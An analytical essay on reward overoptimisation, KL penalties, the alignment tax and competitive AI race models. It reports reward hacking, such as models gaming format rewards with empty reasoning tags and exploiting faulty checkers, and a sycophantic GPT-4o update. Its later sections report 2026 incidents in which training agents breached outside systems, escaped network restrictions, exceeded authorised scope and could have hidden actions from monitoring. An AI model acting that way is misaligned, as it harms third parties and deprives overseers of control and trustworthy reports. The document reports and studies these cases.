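Both lines of work measure the proxy's accuracy on behaviour near the reference policy, but they use the result differently. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a good correlation there does not make unrestricted optimisation safe. All their proxies were positively correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and all failed when a policy differed enough from the reference policy. The correlation is informative only when considered together with the size of that difference.

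Bakshi and Bose measure the correlation ρ between learned and true return across the planner's candidate plans, and use it to predict whether search will help. In theory, true return initially rises with distance d at a slope of √2 · ρ standard deviations per unit. A perfect reward model, with ρ = 1, would reach a slope of √2, which Aouad and colleagues prove is the limit for any policy. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in 11 of 13 settings.

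Held-out accuracy would have been a misleading guide to how much performance caution sacrifices. The drawer reward model with 500 labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true reward on the planner's proposals was 0.07, so search could gain almost nothing and caution sacrificed little. The Hopper reward model's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 step by step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals, so refusing to search with it would have forgone a real improvement.

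*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with large reward models and a physical robot. The researchers trained robot policies to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that judges camera images. This raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot arm, the policies trained on the reward model opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the completion signal.

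The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, which made it look accurate, but most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Those failures scored well above the average attempt, so training made them more common along with the successes.

Luo and colleagues could predict this before training by scoring the initial policy's attempts and checking whether any type of failure scored higher than the attempts it would replace. The prediction was right in all nine studies where they tried it. They then removed the error by rescoring each attempt on images altered to put every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place. Training on the corrected scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same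 as training on the true completion signal.

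## Effects on language-model benchmarks

Robotics researchers can compare every run with a true return. The nearest equivalent for language models is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. No reward model computes the score, so overoptimisation cannot inflate it the way it inflates a learned reward. But most benchmarks test abilities that the reward model was not trained to assess, such as translation or algebra. A lower benchmark score after training may mean that the developer held optimisation back too much, which calls for more optimisation, or that training damaged an ability the model already had, which calls for less.

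### The before-and-after formula

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses on general benchmarks after alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

alignment tax = Φ(model before alignment) − Φ(model after alignment),

where Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks. A negative tax means that training improved the score.

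The formula compares an aligned model with its starting point, whereas the capability cost of caution is the difference between two aligned models that differ only in how far the developer let optimisation go. Few benchmark experiments locate the gold-reward peak, so researchers usually measure this cost against a run without the restraint.

A developer cannot tell whether caution helped from the alignment tax alone, which is a model's score before alignment minus its score after. The developer also needs the score from an unrestrained run. Suppose a model scores 70 before alignment, 67 after a cautious run and 62 after an unrestrained one. The cautious model has an alignment tax of 3, but it scores 5 points higher than the unrestrained model. If the three scores are 40, 55 and 65 instead, the tax is −15, but the cautious model scores 10 points lower than the unrestrained one.

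The tax also has causes that have little to do with how far the model moved. Sun and colleagues focus on safety updates that interfere with existing skills, but also list data choice, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity. For example, a model that has learned to refuse too readily loses points on questions it could still answer.

Their own remedy changes the direction of training updates rather than limiting how far training moves the model. They compute gradients on a small set of general tasks and remove from each safety update the part that lies along those gradients. When they applied this to supervised fine-tuning (training on written answers) followed by DPO, the average gain over the starting model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for one model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for another. That average combines safety and capability scores,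 so it does not measure the loss of capability alone.

### Where staying close preserved abilities

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that training OpenAI's InstructGPT with reinforcement learning against a reward model lowered its scores on several public language benchmarks. As Lambert describes, they added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data. This restored much of the lost performance with little reduction in reward. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP.

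Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged the weights of the model before and after RLHF. The averaged model recovered some of the benchmark performance lost during RLHF, and it balanced reward and retained ability better than the other methods they compared.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and measured changes on 28 benchmarks. In the medium-sized models, giving the starting model more weight in the average reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain on legal tasks. Restricting training to low-rank updates, which change the weights in fewer independent directions, had the same trade-off.

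These tests used models already trained on written answers, which was the most damaging form of training in the study. In a controlled comparison, it lowered general scores by 12.7% on average, while DPO lowered them by 2–3%. DPO repaired some of the damage when it came second. Training on written answers left the Llama models' instruction following 13.5% below its starting level, and DPO brought it back to 1.7% below. The coverage of their answers rose from 14.1% below the starting level to 4.8% above. The sign of the tax can therefore depend on the baseline, since the final Llama models had a small tax on instruction following compared with the original model, but the DPO stage alone had a large negative tax.

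### Forgetting and KL divergence

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for this difference. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it learns from the model's own outputs. Training on written answers instead pulls the model towards outputs it might rarely have produced. According to Lambert's lecture, learning from the model's own outputs accounted for the whole difference in forgetting, and lowering the probability of bad answers had no discernible effect.

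In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96. The fit was looser for language models. Their KL divergence averages over the original model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. The result is a reason to prefer the policy closer to the original model when two policies do equally well on the new task, but it does not show how much new-task performance a tighter KL limit would lose.

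An explicit penalty may add little protection if reinforcement learning already stays fairly close to its starting point. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this by removing the KL term from GRPO on vision tasks. On one benchmark, accuracy was 73.6% without the penalty and 74.7% with it, and forgetting was 22.9% without it and 20.0% with it. On the other, accuracy was 13.1% without the penalty and 14.6% with it, and forgetting was 8.2% without it and 6.7% with it. All four differences favour the penalty, but each is smaller than the variation the paper reports. At these settings, the penalty had no visible cost and at most a modest benefit.

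Moving a model further can also damage it suddenly. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines 48 ways of fine-tuning a model after reinforcement learning. Most moved it by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and beyond 0.3 the reward model's helpfulness score collapsed. Divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.3 nats per token is 60 nats for a 200-token answer. A per-answer limit would therefore have to grow with answer length to match this threshold.

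### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Several developers have explained why they omit the KL penalty when they train reasoning models on checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training on competition mathematics, drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral AI (2025) gives a similar reason in *Magistral* and also considers the computation needed to run a copy of the reference policy unjustified. More recently, as Lambert reports, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

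These design decisions do not measure how much the penalty would have lowered benchmark scores. *DAPO* reports how much several of its changes improved the score, but it does not report the effect of removing the KL term. Measuring that effect requires a comparison in which only the penalty changes.

Liu and colleagues ran such a comparison with two Qwen models trained on 7,300 mathematics problems. The reward gave points for a correct answer and for the right format. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks.

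| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Penalty with no restraining effect | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| Standard penalty | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| GRPO's approximation | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

With the standard penalty, the larger model achieved less than half of its possible gain in mathematics and about a quarter of its possible gain in general reasoning. All the trained models had a negative alignment tax, since every average rose above its starting value. For the larger model with the standard penalty, the before-and-after formula would therefore show a 9.1-point improvement in general reasoning but exclude the further 29.6 points that the penalty prevented.

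The scores in the third row differ from those without a penalty by up to 0.4 points in mathematics and 3.4 in general reasoning, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The effective penalties lowered scores by far more.

Some of the general gain probably did not come from better reasoning. Before training, the larger model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program recognised. After training without a penalty, it scored 81.7%. Part of that rise may reflect learning to state an answer clearly, a harmless change that the penalty also limited.

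The penalty was also very strong, with β = 0.5 in every penalised run. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5. A model that initially answers a question correctly 10% of the time can then reach only 45% on that question. With β = 0.05, the value that Lambert gives for the open-instruct training library, the odds could rise by a factor of about 500 million, so the penalty would hardly limit the final policy. Liu and colleagues' results show how much capability can be lost under one strong penalty, but not how much would be lost under a tuned one.

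### Resets and very small penalties

Developers can also keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. *ProRL* (2025), a recipe from NVIDIA for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model. The paper credits the penalty with preventing overfitting and keeping long runs stable. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models with no earlier training in reasoning, whereas *ProRL* started from a model that could already reason.

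In the example with β = 0.5, the chance of a correct answer can rise from 10% to 45% before the first reset and to 86% after it. A test with a fixed reference policy therefore overstates how much a penalty would reduce capability for a developer who resets that policy. But *ProRL* made several changes at once, so its overall benchmark gains do not isolate the effect of the penalty or the resets.

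Removing the penalty sometimes lowers performance. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), runs without it easily collapsed, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Such a small penalty hardly changes which policy is best under the objective, so it probably helped by stabilising training rather than by protecting against errors in the reward.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, reports in his lecture that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty. The 9-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe improved on tasks unlike those in its training set, from 46.2% to 55.3% on a benchmark of bugs in real software and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics. Without scores on the same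 benchmarks for a model trained with the penalty, we cannot tell how much of these gains depended on omitting it.

The recipe has no KL penalty, but it still restrains the model in other ways. It skips updates to tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the model being trained and the version that generated the text. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, so Ivison and colleagues used a form of early stopping. They evaluated the model every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks.

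### Checkers also make mistakes

When a reliable checker supplies the reward, a KL penalty has few reward errors to protect against. Experiments with such checkers can therefore measure how much improvement the penalty prevents, but they show little about how much harm it would prevent with a learned reward.

Programs that check answers are not always accurate, though. Ivison and colleagues examined 14,601 of their training tasks with another language model, which classified 76.4% as having checkers too weak to ensure a correct solution and another 10.9% as exposing the answer or the tests. They repaired most of these tasks and dropped those they could not fix. Training on the repaired set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, which is within the margin of error. The repairs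 thus improved performance without requiring the model to stay closer to its starting point.

Rewards for format are especially easy to game. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes earned its format reward with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra pairs of empty tags.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that, in training with a faulty checker, a KL penalty slows both this kind of gaming and real progress. The penalty gives strong protection only while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy exploits a fault in the checker 1% of the time. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.2 nats could exploit it at most 12% of the time. The limit rises to 36% at 1 nat, and beyond 4.6 nats the policy could exploit the fault every time. A penalty loose enough to let a model learn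 difficult mathematics may therefore give no useful guarantee against a fault that the reference policy already sometimes exploits.

### Designing a fair comparison

To measure how much a penalty reduces capability, researchers need to give each method the same amount of computation. Matching the number of training steps does not ensure this, because a penalised run must also evaluate every response with the reference policy. A run that learns faster may also need more samples per step, because many recipes discard a problem when all attempts at it receive the same score. On an easy set of terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues eventually had to generate seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill each batch.

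Each method also needs the same amount of tuning. If researchers try ten learning rates without a penalty and then add the penalty only at the best rate, they favour the run without it. They should also choose checkpoints on one set of tasks and report results on another. *Tmax* used Terminal-Bench Lite for both, so its scores on that benchmark are likely to be slightly too high, but it did not use Terminal-Bench 2.1 to choose checkpoints.

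Researchers can make penalised runs easier to compare by fixing the distance instead of β. Lambert describes how the first RLHF experiments on language models did this with an automatic controller. The controller changed β by up to 2% at each update, raising it when the KL divergence was above its target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance.

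The benchmarks should include abilities that the reward does not cover. In an example from Thede and colleagues, an 80-billion-parameter model trained on legal data changed by less than 1% on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Its answers also became 4.3% shorter, which some users might prefer, so not every change is a loss. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) adds a useful check by measuring KL divergence after each stage of training, using held-out questions from every task, including tasks not trained in that stage.

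Researchers could measure both how much a penalty reduces capability and how much it protects against reward errors by training four models on checkable problems. Two models, one trained with the penalty and one without, would use the checker's result as the reward. The other two, again with and without the penalty, would use a reward model's scores. If the checker is accurate and grades all four models, the first pair shows how much capability the penalty removes when the reward is right. The second pair shows the penalty's net effect when the reward is a flawed prediction. Subtracting the first effect from the second estimates the protection.

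Detecting a small loss of capability also requires a large benchmark. A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of 2.5 points if their errors are independent. Detecting a loss of 1 point at two standard errors would take about 13,000 questions, though fewer would be enough if both models tend to miss the same ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate the models reliably. On such a benchmark, two models can score the same even if conservative optimisation has made one of them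 less capable.

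## How the cost changes what competing developers do

Competition may discourage developers from giving up capability for the sake of caution. The argument is that holding back optimisation lowers a model's measured performance, and customers and investors favour the models that perform best, so a developer that holds back loses customers and investment unless its rivals hold back too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the others.

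The argument doesn't always hold. If developers optimise past the peak of the gold-reward curve, the more cautious one has the better model, and stopping slightly before the peak loses little gold reward. Customers and investors can respond only to what they observe, which may not be gold reward. Being first matters more in some markets than in others. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, note that later entrants can build on the leader's research and wait until they know more about the market. They present their analysis as a pessimistic case in which the first developer has at least a moderate advantage.

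### A race in which safety slows teams down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

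Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

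s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. At this level, no team can do better by changing its own safety alone.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team lowers its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 66% and its payoff to 0.54, while the other team's payoff falls to 0.34. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety. The cuts stop when both teams' safety is at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each team's payoff is 0.25, half of what it was under complete safety.

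Lower enmity changes this result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a team's expected payoff as the expected safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. With e = 0.5, both teams in the example would choose complete safety, each with an expected payoff of 0.75.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk to compensate. If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any safer, the second team would prefer to take a risk and overtake it.

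The parameter µ shows how the cost of caution affects the race. Doubling µ has the same effect as halving the score a team loses by being safe. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Score lost through complete safety, relative to the range of capability | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
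| Equal (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| One tenth (µ = 10) | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Reducing the capability that teams lose by being cautious removes most of the danger in every column. But when the teams know each other's capabilities, cutting that loss to a tenth of its original size still leaves a 10% chance of disaster, because the two teams are sometimes almost level and even a small loss could then decide the race. Adding teams increases the danger when caution greatly reduces capability. With five teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if the teams know no one's capabilities and 83% in the other two cases.

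The model assumes that taking less care always improves a team's score. For reward optimisation, this is true until gold reward peaks, and after that only if something other than gold reward decides the race.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for both possibilities. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A parameter θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The "safety tax" is large when θ is high and small or absent when θ is low or negative, as it might be for autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy unless they were safe. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, doubling both budgets multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71 at θ = 2 and by 1.19 at θ = 0.5. They also find that a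 developer with a large enough subsidy can win the race and be very safe, since its rivals can hardly compete.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and to their own position in the race. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Because the experiment used a simplified game, it cannot show how large the effect is in companies.

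### Liability, reputation and cooperation

Companies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, also gain by reaching the market quickly, yet many of them sell reasonably safe products. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. A developer that expects to pay for a bad model through lawsuits, fines or lost customers has a selfish reason to be careful.

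They doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators may not know either. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A very large harm could cost more than a company can pay, so the company has less reason to prevent it.

The race model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a simple form of reputation. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer ignored safety and refuse its product. An unsafe developer twice as fast as a safe rival would take two thirds of the market instead of half, so ignoring safety is more profitable if the chance of being found out is below 25%. If ignoring safety makes it only 10% faster, the threshold falls to about 5%. Even a modest risk to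 reputation can therefore make caution worthwhile when it slows a developer only slightly, though these figures leave out the cost of the precautions themselves.

Companies could also agree to be careful. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- the companies trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
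- a company gains little by breaking the agreement;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

If caution reduces capability only slightly, that helps with the third and fourth conditions. It doesn't help developers trust each other, and it is difficult to verify how strongly a rival has optimised against a private reward model.

### What buyers can observe

Competition has very different effects depending on whether buyers judge a model by its true quality or by an imperfect measure of it. On the earlier best-of-n curve, gold reward peaks at 1.25. Suppose one developer stops early, at a gold reward of 1.20, while a rival searches past the peak, to 60,000 candidates, and ends at 1.16. If buyers observe gold reward and choose between the two models according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards as the scores, 51% choose the cautious developer. If the rival had stopped exactly at the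 peak, the cautious developer would still attract 49%.

The proxy rewards in the same example are 2.4 for the cautious developer and 3.8 for the rival. If buyers could see only these, 80% would choose the rival, even though its model is slightly worse. A small error in the public measure is enough to reverse the ranking, since the rival would still come first if a leaderboard score were 95% gold reward and 5% proxy reward.

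Leaderboards and user ratings are also proxies, usually different from the one the developer optimised. They are likely to share some of its errors, because similar people produce both kinds of judgement. If raters in both settings like long, confident answers, a developer that overoptimises for those answers can improve its public score while making its model less useful.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

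Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A version of the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that the scores now influence the evaluation of billions of dollars of investment.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

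Choosing the best of several private versions is a form of best-of-n over whole models, and part of the winning score is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper gives two different results, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

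LMArena disputes these estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point Elo lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead to winning 64%. LMArena also says that any provider may test several versions. Under its policy (LMArena, 2025), a privately tested model's score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release.

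Fresh votes remove the luck in a model's score, but the model can still score well by suiting voters' tastes without being better in other uses. To test for this, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and does not represent the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also trained the model on example answers, not against a reward model, so their experiment shows that developers can specialise for a leaderboard but does not measure overoptimisation.

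Llama 4 is a more direct example. An experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but users found that the public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a post that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta thus competed for votes with a different model from the one it released. Nobody published a gold-reward comparison of the two, so we do not know whether the customised version was worse for ordinary users or only different.

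### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI trained its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly with a new reward based on user ratings, and the result shows how such ratings can favour a worse product. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment is that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

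Before launching the update, OpenAI weighed good test results against the doubts of some expert testers. It went ahead because the users who had tried the update responded well, and later said this decision was "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The withdrawal gives some support to the view that the market punishes overoptimisation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the company withdrew the update within days. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. But the punishment came after users had already received the worse model, and OpenAI's explanation gives no figure for lost customers or revenue and doesn't mention pressure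 from rivals. The case shows that a developer can mistake an overoptimised model for a better one, which can happen even without a race.

### Policy changes and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the leader's choice in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that knows its rivals' capabilities can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

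Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both paused some training later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

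OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected the access after about 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with further alignment measures and tests. It resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

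During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that their review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

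OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies made these decisions in response to incidents and safety tests in which agents broke into other systems or exceeded their instructions. They were not acting on measurements of gold reward, and had not found that a reward model's score was rising while the quality of answers fell. The pauses show that developers will sometimes accept a delay while competing, but not how much capability they would give up to avoid overoptimisation.

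### The call for a common pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

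Anthropic and OpenAI were each willing to promise more oversight on their own, while Amodei treated the pace of development as a matter for coordination. The collective action argument predicts this difference, because a company that gives evaluators access falls less far behind its competitors than one that slows down alone.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. In his model, three companies choose what share of their computing to use for making models more capable. Faster progress improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, so it agrees to a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the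 companies maximised their joint value instead, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

In the model, racing companies spend half their computing on capability research and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that probability to 6%. If only one company adopts the same restraint, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

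These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to spend half their computing on research. If competition were half as sensitive to a lead, they would spend about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. The model concerns the speed of development, not the strength of optimisation against a reward model, so its percentages cannot be applied to the capability lost through caution.

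In the same model, a short pause only slightly lowers a company's chance of winning. With Gan's parameters, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by about 2.5. If OpenAI's two pauses delayed it by 25 days in total, and it had started level with two rivals, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 32.0%. Longer restraint would lower the chance further, and a company would have to keep it up without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same.

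On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, external audits and oversight by company boards. Gan points out that it sets no speed limit and no penalties. In his model it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before by moving faster. Audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. If every company raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would also race faster.

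### Whether measured costs have influenced training decisions

No published study appears to link a measured cost of caution to a developer's choice about training. Even the developers who dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models did so without reporting a measured cost.

Researchers expect such costs to matter to developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text. They report that this lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, and they give the small loss as a reason for developers to adopt the method. But the method changes the training text and does not limit optimisation against a reward model, and the paper does not show that any developer adopted it because of the measured loss.

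Evidence of a direct link would probably have to come from inside a company. It might consist of several training runs with different penalties, human judgements of the resulting models, and a record of why the developer chose one of them. If the developer rejected a more cautious model that people liked almost as much, the record could show whether a rival's position on a leaderboard influenced the decision.
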